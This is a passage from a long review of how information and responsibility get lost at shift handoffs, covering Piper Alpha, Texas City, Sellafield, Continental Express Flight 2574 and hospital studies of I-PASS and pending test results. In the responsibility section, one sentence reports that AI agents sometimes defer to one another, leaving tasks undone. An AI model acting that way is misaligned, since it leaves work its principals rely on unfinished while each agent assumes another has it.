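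### How certain the account is

Cullen based his account of the cause on the balance of probabilities, and Macleod and Richardson report that he called it the most likely explanation. The wreckage lay on the seabed, and investigators judged it impractical to recover the equipment. Nobody who saw the gas cloud or the explosion inside the module survived.

An interim government report in September 1988 gave equal weight to a rival explanation, that liquid had entered a gas compressor and broken it open. The Crown later argued that the evidence ruled this out. Another theory began with a fault in the supply of methanol, which the platform injected to stop ice-like solids called hydrates from forming in the pipes. The supply to one key point had roughly halved for about four hours that afternoon and evening. Hydrates might then have stopped pump B and, when the operators tried to restart it,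 blocked the pipe beyond that pump's own safety valve until the valve burst. The Crown accepted that this was technically possible, but it required a complicated chain of events, and survivors' evidence counted against it.

The state of the flange is also an inference. The Herald reported that one lawyer at the inquiry asked Cullen to infer from the evidence about the condensate that the contractor's men had not fitted the flange properly. The contractor's lawyer replied that the truth might never come out and that it was dangerous to speculate. The Crown allowed that, in theory, vapour might have ignited inside the pipe and dislodged a flange that the men had fitted correctly. In a 2018 speech, Cullen said that the flange "was not leak tight", which leaves open why it wasn't.

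The failures of record-keeping are better established than the cause of the explosion, because many witnesses could describe how the platform handled its permits and logs. These failures matter even if hydrates caused the explosion, because the night shift was still preparing to start a pump without knowing that its safety valve was off. Some details of the permit records are reconstructions. CCPS says only that the two permits were "likely" in separate places, and the claim that the valve permit was in the safety office rests mainly on what people normally did with suspended permits.

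Popular accounts often simplify this to a warning that never arrived. In a short safety bulletin, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2005) says that the maintenance crew told the shift supervisor not to use the pump, that the next shift never got the message, and that the crew did not fit a regular blind flange. According to the summary of Cullen's report by the institute's own safety centre, however, the two shifts did discuss the pump, the supervisor did not tell the operators about the valve, and there was a loosely fitted blank on the pipe. Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years* says that the running pump failed at about the time of the shift change and that the paperwork was unseen on a manager's desk. The pump in fact failed later in the shift, and the permit was more probably in a file in the safety office.

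These differences affect the remedy. The message about the pump got through, but the operators had no way of finding out that a second job affected the same machine. Reminding people to pass on messages, which would be the remedy for an undelivered warning, would not have given them one.

### Why nobody had fixed it

Lapses like those of 6 July were routine. CCPS lists missing signatures and gas-test results among the common faults in Piper Alpha's permits. Cullen said in 2018 that there was no set procedure for handoffs and that the permit system was "being operated routinely in a casual and unsafe manner".

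Occidental had received a warning on 7 September 1987, when a rigger died on the platform. A night shift had improvised part of a lifting job without an additional permit and without information that the day shift should have passed on. The company's board of inquiry did not examine how well the two shifts' lead hands had briefed each other, and the changes that followed had no lasting effect. The company pleaded guilty in a case over a worker's death to which a permit failure had contributed. Early in 1988 a senior maintenance technician raised concerns about permits at a meeting at corporate headquarters.

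Managers nevertheless believed that the system worked. The lead safety operator monitored it and reported no problems, and nobody above him checked it independently. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system works, because most omissions at a handoff have no visible consequences. If pump B had kept running that night, the crew would probably have refitted the valve the next day, and the operators might never have learned that it had been off.

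### Texas City: an entry that said too little

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Operators were restarting a unit that included a raffinate splitter, a tall tower that separates lighter from heavier hydrocarbons. They overfilled the tower, and the liquid that overflowed formed a cloud of vapour that ignited.

The night shift had begun the filling. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation, the operator who did it left before the day crew arrived, and the log contained only a single line about bringing some raffinate into the unit, with nothing about how full the equipment was or what the next shift should do. The day operator took over from a colleague who had not done the filling, and more liquid went into a tower that already held too much.

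BP had no firm requirement for what operators should communicate at the change of shift. Later that day they passed important instructions by phone and radio without writing them down, and two of them had different understandings of an instruction about where to send the raffinate. Honeywell's *Effective Shift Handover* lists the failure to log information and the informal handoff among the root causes in the accident report.

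There were many other causes. Cullen mentions a poor understanding of process hazards across the site and the occupied temporary trailers close to the unit. A fuller log entry would not have changed where the trailers stood, but it would have given the day shift a reason to question how much liquid was in the tower before adding more.

Better filing and cross-references, the remedy for Piper Alpha, would not have helped at Texas City, because nobody had written down the important facts. The operator who knew them had gone home. With even a short overlap between the shifts, the day operator could have asked him how full the tower was.

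### Sellafield: a description that changed

In 1983 staff at the Sellafield nuclear site in north-west England accidentally discharged highly radioactive liquid into the sea, believing that the tank they were emptying held liquid suitable for discharge. HSE attributes the accident to a failure of communication between shifts. Ronald Lardner, a psychologist who reviewed the research on shift handoffs for HSE in 1996, traced the mistake to the logs, where the description of the tank's contents had changed over several shifts until it suggested something much less dangerous.

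Suppose the first shift writes "residue from washing out the high-activity tank". The second, in a hurry, copies this as "tank washings". The third uses "washings" to mean slightly dirty rinse water and treats the liquid accordingly. The second shift's abbreviation is reasonable, and none of the three would think they had made an error. The story that Bartlett's readers passed along changed in much the same way.

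A reader has little chance of spotting this kind of loss from the latest entry in a drifting log, because the entry looks complete and uses a familiar word. At Texas City, by contrast, a thoughtful operator could have noticed that one line was not much to go on. The original wording in a drifting log usually survives a few pages back, so anyone who thinks to look can easily correct the error. Reading earlier entries would not have helped the night shift on Piper Alpha, since neither log mentioned the valve.

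Writers can also prevent drift by copying a critical description word for word or by using a fixed set of terms. One stated purpose of HSE's *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* is to make terminology consistent between sites, particularly for workers who move between them. Fixed terms would also keep descriptions consistent between workers who follow one another on the same site.

### What the guidance asks of a shift record

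According to HSE, in a good handoff the outgoing staff prepare, the two sides exchange information, and the incoming staff cross-check what they have heard as they take over. HSE wants the exchange to be face to face and two-way, in speech and in writing, with as much time as it needs. It wants the log to be based on an analysis of what the incoming staff need to know. In earlier guidance, HSE had asked managers how shifts tell each other about maintenance in progress, plant out of service and abnormal conditions. The safety valve on Piper Alpha would have come under maintenance in progress, and arguably under plant out of service too.

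*Safe Communication at Shift Handover* (Adamson, Lardner and Miller, 1995) reports a study of BP's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland, where most of the logs were ruled desk diaries with no set headings, and their content depended on who was writing. The entries mostly recorded what had already happened, with little about what should or might happen next, and the logs had no specific place for safety information. A log like this can be accurate and still omit every unresolved condition.

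Adamson and colleagues interviewed 23 managers and experienced operators about what they needed to know at the start of a shift. They used the answers and the existing logs to draw up five headings for every log in the refinery: safety, maintenance and technical problems, work outstanding, comments, and the signatures of the writers. Other headings, such as plant conditions or environmental matters, appeared only in the logs of posts that needed them. An empty space under "work outstanding" prompts the writer to consider whether any work is unfinished. If writers enter "none" when there is none, the reader can also distinguish a shift that left nothing unfinished from one that forgot to record it.

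They also watched 15 handoffs, which lasted between 1 and 11 minutes. None had all the features they were looking for, such as an overview at the start, a summary at the end and a definite statement about safety. In a fifth of them, the outgoing operator showed no sign of having prepared. Only one person took notes, but every incoming operator read through the earlier logs afterwards, the habit that offers some protection against drift. The observers found no evidence of a misunderstanding in any of the handoffs.

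The study found departures from good practice but could not link them to mistakes, because it recorded no mistakes. The operators had volunteered and knew that someone was watching, so their usual handoffs may have been worse. They all came from one shift in one area. The refinery also had no past incident in which a poor handoff was a known cause, so it would have been hard to show that new logs improved safety.

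The wider evidence was thin too. Adamson and colleagues wrote that industry was working from a "relatively low knowledge-base", and there seems to have been little original research on industrial handoffs since Lardner's review. HSE's advice closely resembles the Grangemouth project's recommendations, but Lardner worked on both that project and HSE's review, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Later writers mostly agree. Safety Solutions' *Handover tools and techniques for high-risk industries* summarises a review in which 12 of 14 papers on energy production made reading the logs a top priority at a handoff, though this doesn't show how many accidents the practice prevents.

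Most of the other evidence comes from accident inquiries, which are much better at showing how information can be lost than how often it happens. Investigators study the handoffs that came before disasters, and nobody counts the suspended permits that went unmentioned and did no harm. HSE notes that most of the accidents it attributes to poor communication at a change of shift involved planned maintenance. This is a good reason to be careful with such jobs, but it does not show how risky any one of them is.

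The case for structured logs therefore rests mostly on their low cost and plausible mechanism. Headings help when a writer knows something but might forget to mention it, as at Texas City. They would have helped less on Piper Alpha, where the operators who kept the control-room log apparently didn't know that the valve had been removed. To find out, they needed the maintenance supervisor to tell them or the pump's permit to mention the permit for the valve.

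## Choosing what to say and checking that it was understood

Most handoffs include a conversation as well as a record. The sender can add what the record leaves out and the receiver can ask about it, which might have helped at Texas City. But the sender has to decide what is worth mentioning, often in a couple of minutes, and neither side can easily tell whether the other has understood. Most experiments on this come from hospitals, where researchers can compare what one doctor meant to say with what the next one understood.

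### Why senders leave things out

After a long shift with a patient, a nurse knows many things that hardly seem worth mentioning. *Patient handoff from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units* reports interviews with staff who treat the same kidney patients week after week. "We already know the patients," one technician said, explaining why they skipped some details. Another said nobody had told the technician on the next shift that a patient was having dialysis without heparin, a drug that keeps blood from clotting in the machine. Staff may not need to repeat the usual facts about a regular patient, but they do need to report changes, which are easy to leave out when skipping details is routine.

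Senders and receivers also disagree about what matters. In *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs*, recovery-room nurses complained of hearing details they found irrelevant or could not follow. When they handed over patients themselves, they saw little value in some of their colleagues' questions.

Interruptions add to the problem. In Saleem and Kadi's *Patient handoffs among general surgery residents in Saudi Arabia* (2022), 39 per cent of residents said they were sometimes interrupted during a handoff. The dialysis staff said they forgot things mostly on hectic shifts, when there is also the most to pass on.

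Experience seems to help less than one might expect. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, used a simulation to compare doctors handing over the same cases. Thirty doctors in Geneva each heard a scripted handoff of four patients, took phone calls from a nurse about some of them and two new ones, and then handed all six over to a colleague. Half were residents and half were supervisors, who had 6.5 more years of experience on average.

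Three senior doctors had agreed on a list of what each handoff should include. On average the participants passed on 52 per cent of it, and the supervisors did no better than the residents. More than 60 per cent of what the participants said was not on the list. A different panel would have drawn up a different list, so these figures are rough. Doctors who talked for longer covered more of the list, which suggests that some of the omissions came from keeping the handoff short.

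### How interns judged their own handoffs

Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, tested whether senders know what receivers have understood. They studied interns (doctors in their first year of training) at a children's hospital in Chicago. After a handoff, the researchers asked the outgoing intern to predict which pieces of information about each patient the incoming intern would name as most important, and the reasons behind them. They then asked the incoming intern what these were.

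The 52 interviews covered 72 patients. For 60 per cent of the patients, the most important item did not reach the receiving intern, although the sender believed it had. The two interns also disagreed about the reasons for 60 per cent of the items. Both still rated the handoffs highly, so a doctor's satisfaction with a handoff is a poor guide to whether it worked.

The handoff conditions were better than in many hospitals. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), the interns met in a room set aside for handoffs, and more experienced doctors supervised them. The interns could also look at their written notes during the interviews, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

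However, the 60 per cent figure measures agreement about importance, so it makes the loss look larger than it was. An incoming intern might know that a child is allergic to penicillin but think her breathing matters more. If the sender had ranked the allergy first, the handoff would count as a failure. The study was also small and covered 59 per cent of the eligible interviews at a single hospital.

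Boaz Keysar, a psychologist who worked on the study, had seen the same overconfidence in other settings. Speakers interpret their own words using everything else they know, so "She's about the same as yesterday" is clear to someone who was there yesterday. Today's Hospitalist's *Problems with handoffs* quotes Arora on the result: "We use vague language and assume people know what we're talking about."

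Tasks were communicated successfully 65 per cent of the time and if-then advice 69 per cent, but plain facts only 38 per cent. This suggests turning facts into instructions where possible. A receiver told only that a patient has weak kidneys may forget it, but "his kidneys are weak, so if he asks for something for the pain, don't give him ibuprofen" includes the fact, when it will matter and what to do about it. The study did not test rewording, though, and tasks may be easier to agree on than facts.

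### Speech, notes and printed sheets

Two small British experiments measured how much information about 12 invented patients was retained over five consecutive handoffs. Pothier and colleagues (2005) studied nurses, and Bhabra and colleagues (2007) studied junior doctors. Both compared three methods: speech alone, speech with the receiver taking notes, and speech with a printed sheet already containing the information.

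| Method | Information left after five handoffs, nurses | Information left after five handoffs, doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | None (all gone after three) | 2.5% |
| Speech and notes | 31% | 85.5% |
| Speech and a printed sheet | Nearly all | 99% |

If the same share of information was lost at every handoff, the nurses who took notes kept about 79 per cent each time and the doctors about 97 per cent. This modest difference compounded, so that after five handoffs the doctors had nearly three times as much left. With so few participants, the difference probably reflects individual note-takers more than the two professions.

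Relying on memory for 12 unfamiliar patients is clearly a bad idea, but real wards seldom rely on it that heavily, because staff usually have charts and can go and see the patient. The result for the printed sheet was also nearly guaranteed, since the sheet is passed on unchanged whether or not anyone understands it. Chang's interns had written notes and still disagreed about what mattered. A sheet also preserves out-of-date entries, so someone has to correct it at every shift.

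### One patient through I-PASS

I-PASS is a set of five headings for both spoken and written handoffs. Paediatricians developed it around 2011 for residents handing over patients at the end of a shift. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver.

TTUHSC El Paso's training slides, *Handoffs Presentation*, describe Mackenzie, a three-year-old who was born prematurely and has cerebral palsy and chronic lung disease. She has just arrived from the emergency department with pneumonia and is having trouble breathing. The table sorts her handoff under the five headings, with four details added for illustration: her usual oxygen level, the potassium test, the oxygen threshold and the feeding restriction.

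| Heading | Mackenzie's handoff | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | She is the sickest child on the ward and could get worse quickly. | The order in which the receiver sees patients |
| Patient summary | She was born early and has cerebral palsy and chronic lung disease. She is on two antibiotics, fluids and continuous albuterol, which opens the airways. Her oxygen level is always a little low. | The history, so that the receiver can tell what is new from what is normal for her |
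| Action list | See her straight after the handoff. Test her potassium at ten, because albuterol can lower it. | Unfinished tasks, and the receiver's responsibility for them |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If she needs more than 50 per cent oxygen, call intensive care at once. Give her nothing by mouth until someone has tested her swallowing. | Decisions that the sender has already thought through |
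| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver sums up: see her first, potassium at ten, intensive care if she needs more than 50 per cent oxygen. | The sender's chance to notice that the feeding restriction is missing |

In the slides, the outgoing resident says only that the receiver may need to consult intensive care if Mackenzie "gets a lot worse". A doctor who has never met her must then decide how much worse is "a lot". If the resident gave a threshold for consulting intensive care, that doctor could draw on the judgement of someone who has watched her breathe.

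Doctors often leave out contingencies when nothing prompts them. In the Geneva simulation, 54 per cent of the handoffs included none. Some of those omissions were reasonable, since the expert panel saw no need for a contingency in three of the eight cases.

The feeding restriction doesn't fit well under any I-PASS heading. I-PASS has a heading for things to do and another for things that might happen, but none for things the receiver must not do yet, the open conditions that mattered so much on Piper Alpha. The table puts the restriction under the same heading as the contingency plans, where it is easy to miss. One trainee quoted in *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution* wanted handoffs to include "Things NOT to change overnight". A sixth heading for such restrictions would be easy to add.

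The synthesis catches misunderstandings but not omissions, because the receiver can only restate what the sender has said. If the sender had forgotten to mention the swallowing test, even a perfect summary would not have revealed the omission, but asking whether Mackenzie could eat would have.

### Errors at nine hospitals

In the best-known test of I-PASS, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Amy Starmer and her colleagues introduced the method at nine paediatric residency programmes in the United States and Canada. They measured errors at each hospital for six months, spent six months bringing in I-PASS, and then measured errors for another six months, at the same time of year as the first period. Residents had a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play and a computer module. Senior doctors watched handoffs and gave feedback, and posters publicised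 the method.

Research nurses searched patients' records, doctors' orders, incident reports and reports from staff for errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. Over 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable adverse events from 4.7 to 3.3. Handoffs included more of the required content but took about as long, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4 before the change.

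In a before-and-after study, other changes can also affect the results. A hospital might hire more nurses, replace its computer system or have a quieter winter, and the study had no comparison hospitals that went without I-PASS over the same months. The research nurses also knew which period they were in and might have searched less hard in the second.

Starmer has a good reply to the worry that the nurses had become less thorough. If they had, the rate of harm that nobody could have prevented should have fallen too, but it stayed about the same, at 3.0 and then 2.8 per 100 admissions. This argument depends on telling preventable harm from the rest, though, and the two reviewing doctors initially agreed on this in only 72 per cent of cases. Their kappa was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

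Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one hospital they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, which could be chance. Two hospitals started with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions, about twice the next highest rate. Without those two, the combined rate fell from 17.3 to 15.1, a drop of 13 per cent instead of 23. Very high rates often come down somewhat on their own, so the smaller figure may be a better guide for an ordinary hospital.

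Medication errors, the largest group, hardly changed. Errors in taking a patient's history or examining the patient fell from 43 to none. Better handoffs could plausibly have prevented some of these, but it is hard to see how they could have prevented all of them, so staff may have become less likely to report such errors, or reviewers may have classified them differently.

Even if the whole improvement is real, the study cannot show which part of the programme produced it. For example, residents may hand over more carefully when they know a senior colleague is listening, whatever headings they use.

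### Harm that residents reported

Between 2015 and 2017, Starmer, Spector and colleagues extended the programme to 32 hospitals, including community hospitals and adult wards (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023). The share of spoken handoffs that usually or always had all five elements rose from 20 to 66 per cent, and the share of written ones from 10 to 74 per cent. Reported cases of minor harm from handoffs fell from 17.5 to 9.3 per resident per year, and those of major harm from 1.7 to 0.9.

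These figures come from a survey, not from patients' records. Each month the researchers asked residents how many of their recent patients had been harmed because of a problematic handoff. To report a case, a resident has to learn that the patient was harmed, trace the harm to the handoff, and remember it for up to four weeks. A night resident may never hear what happened to a patient the next afternoon. Chang's interns also gave high ratings to handoffs in which the main point had not got through, so residents may be poor judges of when a handoff is to blame.

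Training could bias the reports in either direction. Residents who have learned to recognise a good handoff may notice more bad ones, making the programme look worse than it is. After a year of coaching and publicity, they may also be less inclined to blame the new method. The survey cannot separate these effects from a real change in harm. The handoff quality scores have a similar weakness because they came from senior doctors who championed the programme.

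The organisers chose the 32 hospitals from 80 applicants, partly for their institutional support and the strength of their teams, so less enthusiastic hospitals might do worse. Several of the researchers, including Starmer, hold shares in a company that trains hospitals to use I-PASS. They designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no connection to the company analysed the data.

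The larger study strengthens the case in one respect, by showing that other hospitals can change how their residents hand over patients when they have outside coaching. Christopher Landrigan, one of the researchers and a co-founder of the company, says in *I-PASS reduces harm and improves communication* that earlier tests took place where the developers worked.

### Studies with a comparison group

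AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV* reviewed research up to mid-2024 on structured handoffs within a ward. It found 13 studies, only four of them randomised. Two of those four tested I-PASS, one in American intensive care units and one in children's intensive care units in Argentina. Both used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit eventually adopts the new method, but at a randomly assigned time, and the units still waiting serve as controls. Neither trial found a significant effect on patients' outcomes.

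AHRQ points out that many of the outcomes in these trials, such as length of stay, were not sensitive enough to detect an improvement in handoffs. That is a fair defence of I-PASS in general, but it is less convincing for the Argentine programme, which aimed to reduce adverse events.

A third randomised trial tested a different format, ISBAR3, on seven intensive care wards in Germany. Doctors had a tablet that showed a handoff checklist during some periods and a checklist about matters such as vaccinations and insurance during others, so that any effect of having a new device would be the same in both. Among 1,038 admissions, deaths, length of stay and returns to intensive care did not differ significantly, although patients in the ISBAR3 periods had better organ-function scores on their first day. The doctors received only brief instructions, so the trial mostly tested the effect of headings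 without training.

Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found something similar in a non-randomised study, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*. Written handoffs were still markedly better after 18 months, but the researchers found no significant change in readmissions or the complications they counted.

AHRQ concluded with "moderate" certainty that I-PASS probably improves patient outcomes. The reviewers would have rated the certainty "low" on study design alone, but they raised it partly because the theory behind structured handoffs is strong and similar methods have worked in aviation. They also acknowledged that almost all the evidence of benefit comes from I-PASS's developers. "Moderate" seems a little generous. The studies leave little doubt that training changes what doctors say to each other, but it is much less certain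 how much harm this prevents.

Later research has not settled the matter. *Impact of I-PASS handover training on compliance and communication quality*, a 2026 audit, reports that use of structured tools rose from 0 to 100 per cent, based on 13 responses.

Bietke, Lang and colleagues (2025) used a more informative design in *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department*. They observed 107 handoffs from ambulance crews to the staff of a German children's emergency department. After a period with no set format, they introduced one called ISOBAR with a poster and spoken reminders, removed the poster and reminders, and then brought them back. If performance rises and falls with these prompts, a general trend is a less likely explanation for any improvement.

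Crews passed on 22 per cent more key facts in the last period than in the first, in about the same time. Fifteen minutes after a handoff, doctors remembered 16 per cent more. The main measure, an efficiency score, rose when the prompts were introduced and fell when they were removed, but in the last period it was not significantly above its starting level. The trial did not track what happened to the children.

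### Questions, listening in and read-back

Other workplaces have developed their own ways of checking what a receiver has understood. In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) listed 21 handoff strategies and looked for evidence of each in earlier observations from NASA's space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto.

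In all four settings, people handed over face to face and the receiver could ask questions. Receivers also found things out for themselves. Incoming operators at the nuclear plants walked along the control panels and read recent log entries before the conversation, so they knew what to ask.

Mission control had the most thorough process for checking that a handoff was understood. An incoming controller read the log, looked at the displays and listened to the audio channels before talking to the outgoing controller. Supporting staff gave their own updates, and the incoming controller then briefed the flight director. The outgoing shift could hear all of this over the audio system and correct any mistakes. The two shifts then worked side by side for an hour.

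Controllers also explained their team's position on decisions that someone might reopen. One outgoing controller thought a power unit with a hydraulic leak should stay off during the shuttle's return to Earth. Passing on this view and the reason for it prepared the next controller to defend it if the question came up again. Chang's interns often failed to convey that kind of reasoning.

Receivers asked 75 questions across 16 of the mission control handoffs. Most were meant to get more detail, raise a new topic or check the receiver's own understanding, but eight, such as "Do you know that for sure?", were attempts to catch an error. A question like that can expose a mistake the sender is confident about, while a summary by the receiver would only repeat it.

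Patterson and colleagues found no evidence of two of the 21 strategies in any of the four settings: having the receiver read information back, and covering topics in the same order every time. I-PASS includes both. The finding doesn't show that they are useless, because the observers had been studying other things and may not have written down a quick read-back, and nobody tested whether any of the strategies worked. The controllers and dispatchers also had displays that showed the state of the system at a glance. A doctor taking over a ward has nothing comparable and depends more on what the sender says.

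Read-back is also uncommon in hospitals unless staff have been trained to do it. In the Geneva simulation, all 30 doctors asked questions about the handoff they received, but only one summarised what they had heard, and only for one patient. Ambulance staff in Scotland reported more read-back in the survey *Critcomms*, where 51 per cent said that receivers read information back to them. A "thank you" was more common, though, and it ends the conversation without confirming what the receiver heard. In the same survey, 84 per cent said they had to repeat themselves at least sometimes.

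Repeating the sender's words works well for a dose or a phone number, where a single wrong digit matters. It tests understanding less well than a summary in the receiver's own words, because a receiver can repeat "potassium at ten" without knowing what to do with the result. Summarising seems to be teachable, since the share of handoffs in which the receiver gave a high-quality summary rose from 31 to 83 per cent in the 32-hospital study.

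### The case against a fixed form

Patterson, Michael Cohen, Brian Hilligoss and the emergency physician Robert Wears have all argued that sender and receiver use a handoff to work out together what is going on with the patient, as well as to pass on information, and that a fixed form can get in the way. *Improving the Accuracy of the Gynaecology Handover Process* summarises a study by Behara, Wears and others that similarly describes both parties as constructing the account that passes between them.

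*Clinical Handover as Craft, Not Checklist*, a 2026 opinion article based on two years of fieldwork with emergency department staff, describes how clinicians reshape a patient's story for each recipient because relevance depends on the listener. The nurse who decides how urgently a patient needs attention wants a different account from the doctor at the bedside. A resident who looked after the patient last week needs to hear what has changed, and going through every heading on a checklist would waste time and make the changes harder to notice.

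A form may also narrow what people talk about. HealthManagement (2013) warns that standard formats could discourage questions and draw attention away from unusual information. Asking "any questions?" because the form requires it will not help much if the two people don't communicate well. *Handover patterns* (Ilan, LeBaron and colleagues, 2012) adds that the advice to standardise rests mostly on expert opinion and on research with trainees, who may need more guidance than experienced doctors.

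Supporters of I-PASS can answer some of these criticisms. Its last item requires the receiver to speak, and handoffs at the nine hospitals took no longer after they adopted it. The Geneva doctors had no set format and left out about half of what the experts considered essential. Supervisors left out as much as residents, so experience did not make up for the lack of a format. In the German ambulance trial, the department's doctors remembered more in the last period than in the first, although they had less experience on average.

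The critics have a stronger point about how researchers measure success. The nine-hospital study counted a handoff as having an action list if the sender said there was nothing to do, and as having contingency plans if the sender said none were needed. A sincere "nothing to do" is useful, as "none" was in the Grangemouth logs. But a tired resident can say the same words for every patient, which raises the score without telling the receiver anything.

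Evidence on whether formats suppress questions is limited. In the German trial, staff asked an average of 1.7 questions per handoff before the format was introduced, 1.4 while the reminders were in place, and 2.9 after the researchers removed them. The critics could read the lower figure during the reminders as a sign that the format discouraged questions, but it could equally mean that clearer handoffs left less to ask about.

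The same trial gives some support to a looser approach. Only about half of the handoffs after the format was introduced followed it fully, and these were not significantly more efficient or better remembered by staff than the others. The trial included so few handoffs that it could have missed a modest advantage, but most of the benefit may come from having the headings in mind. If so, experienced colleagues could safely take the topics in whatever order suits the patient, as long as the receiver sums up at the end.

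## Making clear who is responsible after the transfer

A receiver can hear and repeat every fact correctly and still leave a job undone because they think it belongs to someone else. In the waterworks example, both operators knew that someone had to ring the laboratory at ten, but nobody did.

### Control, duty and answerability

Control and responsibility can pass at different moments. Responsibility includes both the duty to act when needed and accountability afterwards for what happened, and these can fall to different parties.

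Suppose a ward agrees at two o'clock to take a patient from the emergency department but has no free bed until eight. The ward's doctors are now responsible for planning her treatment, but the emergency nurses at her bedside still control her care. She is due an antibiotic at six. The emergency staff may think the ward will arrange it because she is now the ward's patient, while the ward staff may think the emergency department will carry on treating her until she arrives. If she misses the dose, the hospital may hold accountable a ward consultant who has never met her, much as drivers can be blamed for a crash when automation hands back control too late.

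If each department leaves a patient's antibiotic to the other, there is a gap in responsibility. If both give it, there is an overlap, and the patient gets a double dose.

Gaps in responsibility are likely when nobody has to say they accept a task. The sender takes silence for agreement, while the receiver may not realise there was anything to agree to. Having several possible receivers makes this worse, because each can assume another will do the task. AI agents sometimes defer to one another in the same way. The risk is probably greatest for tasks due after the sender has left, because the sender won't be there to notice if they aren't done.

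Overlaps occur when the sender doesn't have to say that they have handed over responsibility and keeps working, out of habit or concern, after the receiver has begun. *The Handover-Takeover Process (Operational ATC Positions)*, a page on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, lists hazards of air traffic handoffs that include an outgoing controller in a hurry to leave and an incoming one in a hurry to start. Leaving too early tends to produce a gap, and starting too early tends to produce an overlap.

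### Continental Express Flight 2574

On the morning of 11 September 1991, a Continental Express commuter plane broke up in the air near Eagle Lake, Texas, killing all 14 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the accident to maintenance in the airline's Houston hangar the night before (*Britt Airways, Inc., d/b/a Continental Express Flight 2574 In-Flight Structural Breakup*, 1992).

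The job was to replace the de-icing boots, strips bonded to the front edges of the horizontal tail. To change a boot, mechanics remove the whole front edge on that side. About 47 screws on top and another 47 underneath hold it in place. The tail was about 20 feet up, so nobody on the ground could see the upper screws.

The job belonged to the night shift, but an evening supervisor started it early to help them. He did not give his mechanics the work cards, where they would have noted any unfinished work, because the cards were in the night shift's package. Two mechanics began on the right side. A quality inspector volunteered to help and took out the upper screws on the right, then those on the left. The lower screws on the left were still in, so the front edge on that side stayed in place.

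Over the next hour or so, several people asked about the work or reported on it:

- The night supervisor asked whether work had started on the left side. The person he asked was another evening supervisor, who was in charge of a different aircraft. That supervisor looked up at the tail and said no. The night supervisor decided to change only the right boot and said he would return the left one to stock.
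- The night inspector arrived early and read the inspectors' turnover sheet before the evening inspector had written anything about the aircraft. The evening inspector later wrote that he had "helped the mechanic remove the deice boots", and went home.
- One of the evening mechanics reported to the supervisor of the other aircraft, who sent him to a night mechanic. That night mechanic did not end up working on the tail. He said he had passed the report on to a colleague, who did not remember getting it.
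- The night mechanic who did get the job was told to ask "the second shift supervisor", without being told which one. He too asked the supervisor of the other aircraft, and heard about some stripped screws on the right side.

The supervisor who had started the job left at about eleven without speaking to any of the other supervisors.

The night shift moved the aircraft outside, where no light shone on the tail, and refitted the right side. An inspector climbed up to help and did not see that the upper screws on the left were missing. A night inspector also signed for the finished work. The work card listed the job as requiring a special inspection, but he thought this was a mistake and only walked round the tail. The aircraft flew to Laredo at seven without incident. On the way back it flew faster, and the left front edge tore off.

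The supervisor who started the job had the duty to hand it over, but people took their questions and reports to his colleague, who was nearby and willing to answer. By giving one report and accepting another, the colleague had, in the NTSB's words, "in effect, assumed responsibility" for the aircraft. He may not have seen it that way, because he had his own aircraft to look after.

The board thought the accident would most likely not have happened if any one of several people had handed over properly. That seems right for the inspector, who knew about the screws because he had removed them. It is less certain for the two mechanics, whose reports would have helped only if they knew what he had done on the left side.

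Most of the board blamed maintenance and inspection staff for not following procedures, and named management's failure to enforce them as a contributing factor. One member, John Lauber, dissented because he thought management had helped to cause the accident. The airline had not filled the posts of lead mechanic and lead inspector, and he believed this had "diffused and diluted the chain of authority and accountability". The government's maintenance inspector did not consider the missing lead mechanic a breach of the rules, because supervisors did that job instead. But the sequence of events supports Lauber's point. Filling in every form would probably have prevented the accident, and having one person whom everybody knew to ask might also have prevented it.

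### Test results that arrive after discharge

Patients often leave hospital before all their test results are back. The hospital doctor knows that a result is coming but no longer looks after the patient, and the family doctor who has taken over may not know about the test.

*Patient safety concerns arising from test results that return after hospital discharge* (2005), by Christopher Roy and colleagues, covered 2,644 consecutive patients at two academic hospitals. According to The Hospitalist's *Test Results and Follow-Up Studies*, 41 per cent of them went home with results pending, 2,033 results in all. The researchers rated 191 of these results, from 177 patients (about one in 15 of those discharged), as potentially needing action. When surveyed, the patients' doctors were unaware of almost two-thirds of the results that might need action.

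Roy told the Harvard Gazette, in *Home from the hospital* (2005), that only a very small percentage of pending test results affected the patient's care. This makes it easy for doctors to stop checking, because never looking usually has no consequences. Roy also told Today's Hospitalist, in *The test results are in but the patient has gone home*, that doctors were no more aware of pending results on teams where senior doctors ordered their own tests. Confusion within the team over who had ordered a test is therefore unlikely to be the main reason doctors were unaware of the results.

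*Adequacy of Hospital Discharge Summaries in Documenting Tests with Pending Results* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2009) reviewed the discharge summaries of 696 patients with results pending at two academic centres. Only 16 per cent of the 2,927 pending tests appeared in the summaries, according to Disabled World, and only 67 per cent of summaries named the doctor responsible for follow-up. If these omissions were unrelated, about one pending test in nine would have appeared in a summary that also named the doctor. Medical Xpress (2009) reports that 72 per cent of the results that called for a change of treatment were missing from the summaries.

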